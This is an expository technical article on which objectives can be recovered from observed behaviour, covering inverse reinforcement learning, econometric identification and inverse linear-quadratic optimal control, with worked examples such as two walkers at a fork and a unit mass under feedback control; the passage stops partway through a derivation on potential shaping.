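# Which objectives can be recovered from demonstrated or preferred behaviour

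## Behaviour, objectives and what it means to identify one

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers an agent's objective from its actions. Economists similarly estimate what consumers want from what they buy, and control engineers look for the cost that a controller minimises. In all of these fields, different objectives can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose two walkers, Ana and Ben, come to a fork each morning and both go left. The left path has a view and the right path runs past a dog. Ana wants the view and does not mind the dog, while Ben wants to avoid the dog and does not care about views. Nobody could tell them apart by watching this fork, however long they watched. But fog would remove only Ana's reason for going left, and if the dog moved away, only Ben would lose his. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people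 choose routes, makes the general point that choices reveal payoffs only relative to how the world responds, which options are open, what the chooser knows and what one assumes about chance influences.

### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

Researchers usually model such situations as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in a state (standing at the fork) and takes an action (going left). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, with higher numbers being better. A cost function is the same with the sign reversed.

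A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a view worth 1 three steps ahead adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return. The value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect after taking it, and the table of these values for all states and actions is called the Q-function. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest value in each state.

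Ana gets a reward of 1 for reaching the view and 0 for everything else, and Ben gets −1 for meeting the dog and 0 for everything else. If the walk ends there, left is better than right by 1 for both of them.

### Inference as running a behavioural model backwards

An assumption about how the agent chooses links its reward to its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. In the simplest model, the agent always chooses the best action. Noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) choice allows for mistakes: the agent takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Ana and Ben would then both go left with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, so the noise would not help an observer tell them apart.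 Another common model adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Skalse and Abate motivate it with a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because people who sometimes make mistakes do well to avoid plans that one mistake can ruin.

Let f be the function that maps the true reward function to the data, which might be a policy, a set of choice probabilities or a ranking of trajectories. Unlimited data reveal f's output exactly, but nothing else about the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes reinforcement learning as a mapping from rewards to behaviour and inverse reinforcement learning as the inverse of that mapping. A true inverse exists only if f always maps different rewards to different data.

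Economists had the notion of identification long before machine learning researchers did. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the term's many meanings in econometrics, attributes the textbook case to Philip Wright. In 1915 Wright recognised that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Lewbel calls a quantity identifiable if, given the model, unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it. The model is needed because, on Lewbel's account, even a randomised experiment identifies nothing without assumptions about how the data arose.

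If several objectives remain, they form an equivalence class, the set of all objectives that would produce the same data. Ana's reward and Ben's belong to one class for this fork, but they would lead to different behaviour in fog. Some objectives in a class differ in ways that never affect the best policy in any environment. For example, potential shaping adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of the state, which leaves the best policy the same.

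The class of objectives that fit the behaviour depends on the behavioural model as well as the data. If the model requires only that the agent never take an action worse than another available one, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes, because every action is equally good. If the agent is noisily rational, a zero reward would make it choose each path equally often, so a long record of 73% left turns rules out a zero reward.

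The class rarely has just one member because there are usually more unknown rewards than observable probabilities. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward that depends on state and action consists of |S| × |A| numbers. A policy has only |S| × (|A| − 1) free probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. At the fork, there are two unknown rewards and one observable probability. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists handle this problem, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a common remedy in economics, which is to fix the reward of one action in every state beforehand. This removes the |S| extra unknowns. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". If the fixed numbers are wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions may fail once circumstances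 change.

### What a use of the reward can tolerate

Often nobody needs the reward itself. To predict tomorrow's walk at the same fork in the same weather, one can use Ana's reward for Ben and lose nothing. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, built a framework on this observation. They treat the intended use as a second function, g, which takes a reward to a result such as a forecast or an optimal policy. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data source f if, for every pair of rewards,

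f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Every member of an equivalence class then gives the same result, so it does not matter which one a learning algorithm selects. Predicting a foggy day's walk fails the test because Ana's reward and Ben's give different predictions. Econometrics uses the same criterion. In their dictionary entry *identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) count a function of the unknown parameters as identifiable if all observationally equivalent structures give it the same value, even when the parameters themselves cannot be determined.

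The criterion matters in practice because people usually infer preferences to predict something new. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data provide little evidence about the effect of a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under others. Their model predicted that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This forecast is an example of g in the criterion. Whether to trust it depends partly on whether other preferences that fit the same behaviour would give the same forecast.

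Skalse and colleagues use the same condition to compare two sources of data. One source is at least as informative as another if it separates every pair of rewards that the other separates. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. For example, the walkers might also come to a second fork, where they choose between a path past a dog and a plain path with neither dog nor view. Ana splits her walks there evenly, and Ben takes the plain path 73% of the time. If the walkers choose with a known amount of noise, their choices at the original fork determine the difference in reward between view and dog, and their choices at the new fork determine the difference between dog and plain path. Neither fork makes the other redundant, and together they determine all the differences among the three paths. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources that can't be ranked always leaves strictly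 less ambiguity than either source alone. They also observe that most of the data sources they studied have similar kinds of ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same.

Processing data cannot make it less ambiguous about the reward. If two rewards R₁ and R₂ produce the same data, so that f(R₁) = f(R₂), then h(f(R₁)) = h(f(R₂)) for any computation h applied to that data. For example, one can compute a policy from a Q-function and a distribution of trajectories from a policy. Each step may lose distinctions between rewards, but later steps cannot recover them. If the full Q-function is too ambiguous for some purpose, then so is any record of behaviour computed from it.

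A learning algorithm that returns a single reward has picked one of the rewards compatible with the observed behaviour, using a criterion that its designers chose. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list criteria including the widest margin between the observed behaviour and its alternatives, and maximum entropy, which favours the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. If two algorithms use the same behavioural model and the same unlimited data but return different rewards, the difference comes from their criteria and is not evidence about the agent.

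### Scarce data, slow computation and missing objectives

It is easy to mistake ambiguity for a shortage of data. Metelli and colleagues separate the two by changing the target: instead of one reward, they estimate the whole set of rewards that would make the expert's policy optimal. Their learner may query the environment and the expert in any state. To estimate the set to accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ, over a horizon of H steps with S states and A actions, it needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as

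H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε².

Sampling all states and actions equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data. More data make the estimate of the set more accurate, but they do not narrow the set to a single reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same distribution of data, no estimator that uses only those data can distinguish them.

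Metelli and colleagues show that an assumption that narrows the set of compatible rewards can also make that set sensitive to small changes in the environment. If the reward is assumed to depend only on the state, two environments can have sets of compatible rewards at least 1 apart, on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the difference between their transition probabilities. In their example, the expert's action leads to the first of two outcomes slightly more than half the time in one environment and slightly less than half the time in the other.

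Computation is a separate difficulty, because most methods must solve the agent's decision problem once for each of many candidate rewards. Rawat and Rust explain that the number of states grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. A grid of N points in each of d dimensions has Nᵈ states, so ten points in each of ten dimensions make ten billion. Better algorithms and hardware have made much larger problems solvable. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, by Barnes and colleagues (2024) for Google Maps, estimated 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

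On the other hand, the objective can be completely ambiguous even when a reward that fits the behaviour is trivial to compute. Rawat and Rust point out that, under the model with a bonus for randomness, one can always set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. At the fork this gives about −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right. These rewards differ by 1 and fit the behaviour perfectly, but they don't show whether a view or a dog has anything to do with the choice.

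All of this assumes that some reward function lies behind the behaviour, which need not be true. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no reward function of the standard kind, in which the reward depends on the current step and not on the history. In a version of one of their examples, a walker passes two forks and may go left at either or both, but must not go right twice. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good must make left and right equally good at each fork. Going right twice is then just as good, so the equivalence class for this task is empty. If the acceptable policies may differ in value, a small reward for each left turn is enough to put all three above the fourth. Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if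 it does.

### Two targets of inference

The unknown objective may belong to a person or to a trained model, and one project can raise both questions. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they collect people's comparisons of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a network that scores each answer. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Then they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If the behaviour being studied is the comparisons, the unknown objective is what people want, and f describes how people judge. The chatbot's answers are also behaviour, but there the unknown is whatever the chatbot pursues, and f describes how the trained network turns that into text. The reward model estimates only what people want, so even a perfect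 estimate would leave open what the chatbot came to pursue in training.

A robot trained to copy Ana and Ben at the fork would also go left. It might have learned to seek views, to avoid dogs or to follow the fence that happens to run along the left path, and even a full account of Ana's and Ben's motives would not show which.

For both people and trained models, how much it matters to get the objective right depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that an inferred reward needs to match an agent's real intentions if the purpose is to understand the agent, but not if it is only to imitate it. The available evidence also differs between people and models. Developers know the reward they used in training and can run the same model repeatedly in situations they design, which nobody can do with a person. There is a long record of research on how people choose, but Skalse and Abate still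 regard the standard behavioural models as much too simple for human beings. These models may not describe trained networks any better.

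## Linear control: how many cost functions produce one controller

For a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), engineers can calculate by hand the whole equivalence class of cost functions that produce the same controller. An LQR controls a system that obeys linear equations, keeping it near a target at the lowest quadratic cost. Engineers use LQRs to keep drones hovering, and researchers use them to model how people balance and reach.

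### The regulator and Kalman's question

The state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and velocities measured from the target. The control u is a list of m numbers, such as forces. Two matrices, A and B, describe how fast the state changes:

x′ = Ax + Bu

The regulator chooses u to minimise the total cost from now on:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The symmetric matrix Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and the symmetric matrix R sets the penalty for effort. Engineers usually require Q to be positive semidefinite, which means that xᵀQx is never negative, so that no deviation is rewarded. They require R to be positive definite, so that every nonzero control is penalized.

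Under standard conditions the best control is u = −Kx, where the constant matrix K is the gain. To find it, one solves the Riccati equation for a symmetric matrix P,

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0,

and then sets K = R⁻¹BᵀP. The number xᵀPx is the lowest cost at which the regulator can bring the system back from state x.

Kalman (1964) reversed this calculation in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* He started from a control law and looked for "all performance indices" (cost functions) that make it optimal. He gave a complete analysis for constant linear systems with a single control and a quadratic cost. This work began inverse optimal control, which predates inverse reinforcement learning and is related to it.

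*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Li, Yao and Hu, 2018) reviews the work that followed Kalman's. Anderson extended Kalman's results to systems with several control inputs. In 1973 Jameson and Kreindler derived the costs from matrix equations, though the Q they obtained could vary over time or have negative eigenvalues. Boyd and colleagues later turned the search for Q and R into a convex optimisation problem that a computer can solve. Li and colleagues divide the inverse problem into determining whether any cost function explains the controller and finding those that do.

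Counting already suggests that there will usually be many. A symmetric n × n matrix has n(n+1)/2 independent entries. Multiplying Q and R by the same positive number changes nothing about the behaviour, so one can fix the overall scale. That leaves

n(n+1)/2 + m(m+1)/2 − 1

unknown cost parameters, while the gain has only mn entries. The two counts are equal for one state variable and one control. In every other case there are more unknowns than observed numbers. A quadcopter near hover has twelve state variables and four controls, which makes 87 cost parameters against 48 entries in the gain.

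The count can understate the ambiguity. If R is fixed in advance, Q has 78 unknowns for the quadcopter, and subtracting 48 leaves 30. But Li and colleagues prove that the set of matching state costs has dimension

(n − m)(n − m + 1)/2,

which is 36. The missing six come from a restriction on the gain. Since RKB equals BᵀPB, it must be symmetric, and for four controls this ties six of the 48 entries to the others.

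### A unit mass

Take a mass of 1 on a frictionless track, with position x₁ and velocity x₂. The force u is the only control:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u

Suppose an observer finds that the force is always u = −(x₁ + 2x₂), so the gain is (k₁, k₂) = (1, 2). With a single control, R is just a number, and setting it to 1 fixes the scale. The gain then equals the second row of P, so p₁₂ = 1 and p₂₂ = 2. The remaining entry, p₁₁, has no effect on the force. Written out entry by entry, the Riccati equation becomes

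q₁₁ = k₁² = 1

q₂₂ = k₂² − 2k₁ = 2

q₁₂ = k₁k₂ − p₁₁ = 2 − p₁₁

The weights on x₁² and x₂² must therefore be 1 and 2. The last equation contains two unknowns, and the only limit on q₁₂ is that Q be positive semidefinite, which requires q₁₂² ≤ q₁₁q₂₂ = 2. Every cost of the form

x₁² + 2q₁₂x₁x₂ + 2x₂² + u², with q₁₂ between −√2 and √2,

gives the same controller.

Velocity is the rate of change of position, so 2x₁x₂ is the time derivative of x₁². Over the whole run, the cross term therefore adds q₁₂ times the change in x₁². Because the mass always ends at the target, this equals −q₁₂ times the square of the starting position, which no choice of force can alter. This is a case of potential shaping, without discounting. Controllers with q₁₂ = 1 and q₁₂ = 0 would therefore apply identical forces from every starting point, even though a psychologist might read q₁₂ = 1 as impatience, since it makes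 the cost higher while the mass moves away from the target and lower while it moves back.

Now change the system so that the position also drifts back towards zero by itself:

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂, x₂′ = u

The entries of the Riccati equation become

q₁₁ = k₁² + 2p₁₁

q₂₂ = k₂² − 2k₁

q₁₂ = k₁k₂ + k₁ − p₁₁

With the same weights of 1 and 2 on the squares, the gain now depends on q₁₂. The last column of the table gives the force when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

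| Cross-weight q₁₂ | Gain in the first system | Gain in the second system | Force at (1, 0) in the second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 2) | (−0.24, 1.24) | 0.24 |
| 0 | (1, 2) | (0.19, 1.54) | −0.19 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.50, 1.73) | −0.50 |

The controllers differ even in the direction they push. In the second system x₂ equals x₁′ + x₁, so 2x₁x₂ is the time derivative of x₁² plus 2x₁². As before, the derivative does not affect the controller, but the 2x₁² term changes the penalty on position. With q₁₂ = −1, it changes the effective weight on x₁² from 1 to −1, which explains the push away from the target.

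In the second system, raising q₁₂ by any amount c and lowering q₁₁ by 2c instead leaves the controller unchanged, provided that Q stays positive semidefinite. The equivalence class therefore depends on both the controller and the dynamics, so a change to Q that preserves the controller in one system may alter it in another.

An engineer who assumed from the start that Q has no cross-weights would not notice the problem, because the two entries in the first system's gain would then determine the two unknown weights uniquely and the fit would be perfect. But if the true cross-weight is 1, the engineer will predict a gain of (0.19, 1.54) for the second system, when the true gain is (0.50, 1.73). Economists run the same risk when they fix the reward of one action beforehand.

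In discrete time, the weights on the squared terms can also be ambiguous. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, study regulators that run indefinitely under random disturbances and find that Q is in general not identifiable, even with R fixed. Their two-variable example amounts to a mass whose position p increases by its velocity v at each step. The state costs p² and p² + α(v² + 2pv) give the same controller for small positive α, so the behaviour does not show whether speed is penalized. The additional terms equal α times the change in p² from one step to the next, so they cancel in the long-run average.

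Zhang and Ringh nevertheless construct an estimator whose gain converges to the true gain as noisy data accumulate. The gain is enough for an engineer who only wants to copy the expert in the same system. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026), which covers systems with sudden random shocks, therefore accepts any weights that reproduce the expert's gain.

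### Gains that no cost explains

Many costs fit the gain (1, 2), but no positive semidefinite state cost fits the gain (1, 1), which applies the force −(x₁ + x₂) in the first system. The weight on x₂² would have to be k₂² − 2k₁ = −1, which rewards speed, and no choice of q₁₂ can then make Q positive semidefinite. For positive k₁ and k₂, a gain is optimal for some positive semidefinite state cost only if k₂² ≥ 2k₁.

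Under the gain (1, 1), a mass released at rest overshoots the target by about 16% of its starting distance from it. Under any gain that meets the condition, the overshoot is at most about 4%. An observer who measures a 16% overshoot can conclude that at least one assumption is wrong. The controller may not be optimal, or its cost may not be quadratic with a positive semidefinite Q.

Kalman's own analysis relied on frequencies. For a stabilising controller with one control, the condition is that

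|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1

at every frequency ω. In physical terms, if an outside force shakes the mass, the controller's response must never make the total force larger than the disturbance. For the unit mass, the square of the left-hand side is 1 + (k₂² − 2k₁)/ω² + k₁²/ω⁴. With the gain (1, 1) and ω = 2, this is 0.81, and the total force is about 11% larger than the disturbance.

Even when a model can fail such a test, passing it may leave one cost or many. The gain (2, 2) lies on the border, with q₁₁ = 4 and q₂₂ = 0. Since q₁₂² cannot exceed q₁₁q₂₂, the cross-weight q₁₂ must be zero, and 4x₁² + u² is the only cost that fits. The gain (1, 2) has infinitely many costs and (1, 1) has none. Li and colleagues show that this pattern is general when R is fixed and there are fewer controls than state variables. If a strictly positive definite Q fits, then infinitely many others do too. A unique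 answer is possible only at the edge of the permitted set, where some deviation from the target has zero state cost. They also prove that, for any two different state costs that fit, each is higher than the other in some states.

Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed how easily the test disappears. They allowed the cost to contain products of state and control as well:

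xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu

Every feedback that is linear in the current state is optimal for some cost of this kind. One such cost is (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx), which is zero when u = −Kx and positive otherwise. For the gain (1, 1), this is (u + x₁ + x₂)². Even the force u = x₁, which drives the mass away from the target faster and faster, is optimal for (u − x₁)².

These costs only restate the behaviour, as do rewards defined as the logarithm of each action's probability. Kreindler and Jameson went further and added derivatives of the control to the cost, which makes even linear controllers with internal memory optimal if they are smooth enough. If such terms are allowed, showing that a linear controller is "optimal for some quadratic cost" gives no information about it.

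### What a deadline reveals

If the task ends at a fixed time T, the optimal gain changes as the deadline approaches, so an observer has a function K(t) instead of a single matrix. The cost then usually includes a penalty x(T)ᵀFx(T) on the final state. For the unit mass, the cross term adds q₁₂(x₁(T)² − x₁(0)²) to the cost. The mass may not have reached the target by time T, so this term can vary with the final position, and raising q₁₂ has the same effect as raising the penalty on final position.

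Suppose the observer knows that there is no terminal cost. At a short time s before the deadline, the Riccati equation gives a gain of approximately s(q₁₂, q₂₂). A tenth of a second before the end, the gain on position is therefore about 0.1q₁₂, so the observer can recover the cross-weight q₁₂, which could not be determined from behaviour without a deadline. If the terminal cost F is unknown, though, a change in F can cancel a change in q₁₂, and q₁₂ is ambiguous again. Li and colleagues prove that among the costs that fit the behaviour, each terminal cost goes with exactly one state cost.

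Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove that when R is fixed and there is no terminal cost, the closed-loop behaviour over at least n + 2 time points (four for two state variables) determines Q uniquely. They assume that the system is controllable, meaning that the controls can steer it to any state, that A is invertible, and that no control duplicates a combination of the others. The proof works backwards from the final time. If two state costs give the same behaviour, the last gain that depends on Q implies that their difference must be zero in the directions that the control affects immediately. The gain one step earlier implies the same for the directions that the control reaches in two steps, and so on until no difference is left.

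Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study the case where R is also unknown. They assume that the dynamics and the whole function K(t) are known. These data alone never determine the common scale of Q, R and F. The table lists their conditions for a unique answer.

| Known in advance | Recovered uniquely | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Q and F | R | The rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the whole interval |
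| F | R | The matrix FB has rank m |
| R and F | Q | The system is controllable |
| R and Q | F | The system is controllable |
| R | Q and F | The system is controllable, and a certain matrix built from A and B has full column rank |

The condition in the first row fails if, for example, two thrusters push in the same direction. The ratio in which the controller uses them gives some information about how heavily R penalizes each one, but R then has three unknown entries and the observed split gives only two numbers.

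The second row is the most useful because knowing F can make the rest of the cost function recoverable. At the deadline P equals F, so RK(T) = BᵀF, and the final gain and F together can determine R. If the system is also controllable, R and F determine Q. For the unit mass, an observer who knows the final-state cost can therefore recover both R and Q, as long as that cost depends on velocity.

The last row covers fewer systems than it appears to. Li and colleagues' dimension formula shows that Q and F are not uniquely determined when there are fewer controls than state variables. The rank condition can therefore hold only if there are as many independent controls as state variables, which excludes the unit mass and the quadcopter.

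Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to tie the terminal cost to the running cost. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) confirms that shaping terms create ambiguity beyond the choice of scale. It then fixes the trace of R (the sum of its diagonal entries) and sets the terminal cost equal to αQ, with α known, so the terminal cost can no longer be adjusted freely to cancel a change in Q. The paper gives a criterion for when the cost is unique under these restrictions. But that uniqueness depends on the assumed link between the terminal and running costs, and a cost without that link may fit the behaviour equally well.

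Jean and Maslovskaya (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control Problem in the Non Autonomous Linear-Quadratic Case*, instead assume that the observer has more data, namely the best path between any two states for any travel time. They reduce every cost to the form (u + K₊x)ᵀR(u + K₊x), where K₊ is a particular stabilising gain. This removes the differences that come from shaping. For systems that do not change over time, the reduced cost is almost always unique up to scale. The exceptions are problems that split into independent parts. If one controller moves two unconnected masses, tripling all the cost weights for one of them changes neither path, so the observer cannot tell from the motion which mass is weighted more heavily.

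### Predicting actions without knowing the cost

Many controllers use a receding horizon. They compute the best plan for the next T steps, carry out only the first action, and then replan from the state they reach. An observer therefore sees only the first action of each plan. In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) establish which costs such data determine and what one can predict if the cost remains ambiguous.

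They work in discrete time with known dynamics and a known planning horizon. Besides Q and R, their costs may include linear terms, which shift the most comfortable state or control away from zero. They fix the scale by setting the trace of R to 1. The first action is then always

u = Mx + b,

where M is a matrix and b is a constant offset that appears only if there are linear terms.

Suppose the cost has p unknown parameters and the observer has N pairs of states and actions. Jin and colleagues prove that a unique answer requires both

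p ≤ Nm and p ≤ m(n + 1).

The first limit is that each observed action supplies only m numbers. The second is that all the actions come from the same M and b, which have m(n + 1) entries between them, so the observer can never get more than m(n + 1) independent numbers, however long they watch. Without linear terms, b is zero and the second limit falls to mn. By the earlier count, a cost with all entries of Q and R unknown has more than mn unknowns in every system with more than one state variable.

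Linear terms can help if the researcher knows enough about the cost to describe it with a few parameters, because the offset supplies m more numbers. If all the linear terms are unknown, they add n + m parameters and leave the cost less determined than before. With one state variable and one control, the full cost then has three parameters, but M and b are only two numbers.

Meeting both limits does not guarantee a unique cost. To test uniqueness exactly, Jin and colleagues write down the optimality conditions at each observed state and treat the unseen remainder of each plan as additional unknowns. This gives a system of polynomial equations. If the system has finitely many solutions, a computer can list them and check whether only one is an admissible cost.

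More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues prove that all costs that reproduce the observed actions predict the same action at every state in the affine hull of the observed states, however far that state lies from the data. The affine hull is the set of all weighted averages of the observed states, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. For two states it is the line through them, and for three that do not lie on a line it is the plane through them. The result holds because each cost leads to an action of the form Mx + b at state x, and two functions of this form that agree at several points also agree at every such average of them. If there are no linear terms, the weights need not add up to 1, and agreement extends to the whole linear span of the observed states.

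By the same reasoning, observing a new state inside the hull cannot rule out any cost that fits the earlier observations, so an experimenter should look for states outside it. If only the linear terms are unknown, with Q and R given, one exact observation provides all the information about them that behaviour can give. At least n dimensions of those terms remain undetermined, but every candidate that fits the observation predicts the right action everywhere.

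Outside the hull, Jin and colleagues can only bound the error. It is at most the size of the difference between the inferred M and the true M, multiplied by the distance from the state to the hull. An observer who doesn't know the true M cannot calculate this bound without an independent limit on the size of that difference.

The argument needs only linear feedback, so it applies to the unit mass. Under the force −(x₁ + 2x₂), a mass that starts at position 1 with velocity −1 slows down smoothly, and its velocity always equals minus its position, so every recorded state lies on one line. Along this line, a controller with the gain (2, 3) applies the same force, and that gain is optimal for the cost 4x₁² + 5x₂² + u². If the mass instead starts at rest at position 1, the first controller applies a force of −1 and the second a force of −2. The bound gives an error of at most √2 × 1/√2 = 1, which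 equals the difference between these forces.

A second recording from a state off the line would determine the gain and make every later prediction exact, but q₁₂ would remain as uncertain as before. The ambiguity in the cost therefore doesn't affect predictions of forces in the same system. These predictions don't require a cost at all, since fitting a linear relation between states and actions would work equally well.

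An inferred cost becomes useful when the dynamics or the planning horizon changes, but the guarantee assumes that both stay the same. Jin and colleagues tested a change of horizon in simulation. Their expert controlled a position and a velocity and planned ten steps ahead. Given R and eight exact observations, they inferred Q and used it to predict, at 1,000 new states, the actions of controllers that planned only four or two steps ahead. They compared these predictions with those from a directly fitted policy and from an older method that treats the eight actions as parts of a single plan.

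| Method | Mean error, 4 steps | Mean error, 2 steps | With noise, 4 steps | With noise, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost inferred with replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Cost inferred as a single plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Directly fitted policy | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

The fitted policy does worst because it cannot adjust to a shorter horizon. Treating the actions as a single plan roughly doubles the error when the data are exact, but this disadvantage almost disappears when the recorded actions contain noise equal to 5% of their typical size.

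Even the best method makes errors with exact data, and its estimate of Q differs from the true Q by 0.24 (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries). More observations of the same controller would not have corrected this, because Q has three unknown entries here and the gain has only two. A range of cost functions therefore fits the ten-step controller perfectly, and they lead to different actions when the controller plans only two steps ahead.

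## Demonstrations: rewards that an observed policy cannot tell apart

Engineers can write out a regulator's equivalence class by hand because the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. Drivers, shoppers and farmers choose among separate actions in environments without that structure, but theorists have also found the complete class of rewards compatible with their behaviour. The size of this class depends on whether the demonstrator always takes the best action or sometimes takes a worse one. In both cases, we assume that the observer knows how the environment works and how heavily the demonstrator discounts the future, and has watched long enough to know the policy exactly.

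### Demonstrators who always choose the best action

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Let the reward depend only on the state, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and Pₐ the matrix for some other action a. The state values V under the observed policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

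Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition on R in a few lines. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so the observed action is best if the states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. This means P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state, or

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

A constant reward satisfies all these inequalities with equality, so, like a reward of zero, it fits every policy in every environment.

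For a small example, take a traveller who starts at home, goes to town A or town B, and continues from there to the end of the trip. Each of the four moves has a reward: a for reaching A, b for reaching B, a′ for leaving A and b′ for leaving B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip through A is worth a + 0.9a′ and the trip through B is worth b + 0.9b′. If the traveller never errs and always goes to A, the observer learns only that

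a + 0.9a′ ≥ b + 0.9b′.

The traveller may love A, dread B or have no preference at all.

Skalse and colleagues describe the whole class for rewards that may also depend on the action. To build any reward with the same best actions as the original, choose a function Ψ of the state and set

R₂(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] − d(s,a),

where E averages over the possible next states s′. The penalty d(s,a) is zero if a is one of the best actions under the original reward and can be any positive number if it is not. Under the new reward, a best action in state s is worth exactly Ψ(s) and every other action is worth d(s,a) less.

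If each state has a single best action, one can freely choose |S| values of Ψ and |S| × (|A| − 1) penalties. Together these are |S| × |A| numbers, as many as the reward contains. Perfect behaviour therefore constrains the reward only through inequalities, not equations. Ties are the exception, because a traveller who never errs but goes to A on some days and B on others must find the two trips equally good.

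Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes each of the best actions at least some of the time, so a traveller who always goes to A must strictly prefer it. This rules out a constant reward. Ng and Russell's inequalities allow for ties that the demonstrator always breaks the same way, so a constant reward remains possible.

In practice the observer has a record of trips rather than the full policy, and a demonstrator who never errs may never visit some states. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states can take almost any values, as long as the moves leading there are unattractive enough to keep the demonstrator away.

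### Rules for picking one reward

Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions degeneracy. To choose among the solutions, their algorithm limits the size of each reward and maximises the sum of the margins between the best and second-best actions, minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty favours simple reward functions with many zeros. A linear program finds the answer efficiently.

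Apply this recipe to the traveller who always goes to A, with every reward limited to between −1 and 1. The margin is a + 0.9a′ − b − 0.9b′. Raising a by one unit adds 1 to the margin, while raising a′ by one unit adds only 0.9, so the result depends on the weight of the penalty:

| Penalty weight | Reach A | Reach B | Leave A | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Between 0.9 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
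| Above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The traveller behaves the same way in all three rows, but a number the analyst chose determines whether the algorithm infers an interest in leaving A, or any interest at all.

The choice of reward is harmless for imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward, but its policy performs almost as well as the expert's under that unknown reward. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) regard the margin, Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods as heuristics that suit imitation but not the study of preferences or transfer to a new environment.

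### Potential shaping

Some members of the class are equivalent for a reason that has nothing to do with the particular environment. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward R with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. If the task has an end, Φ must be zero there.

To see why it leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

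[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

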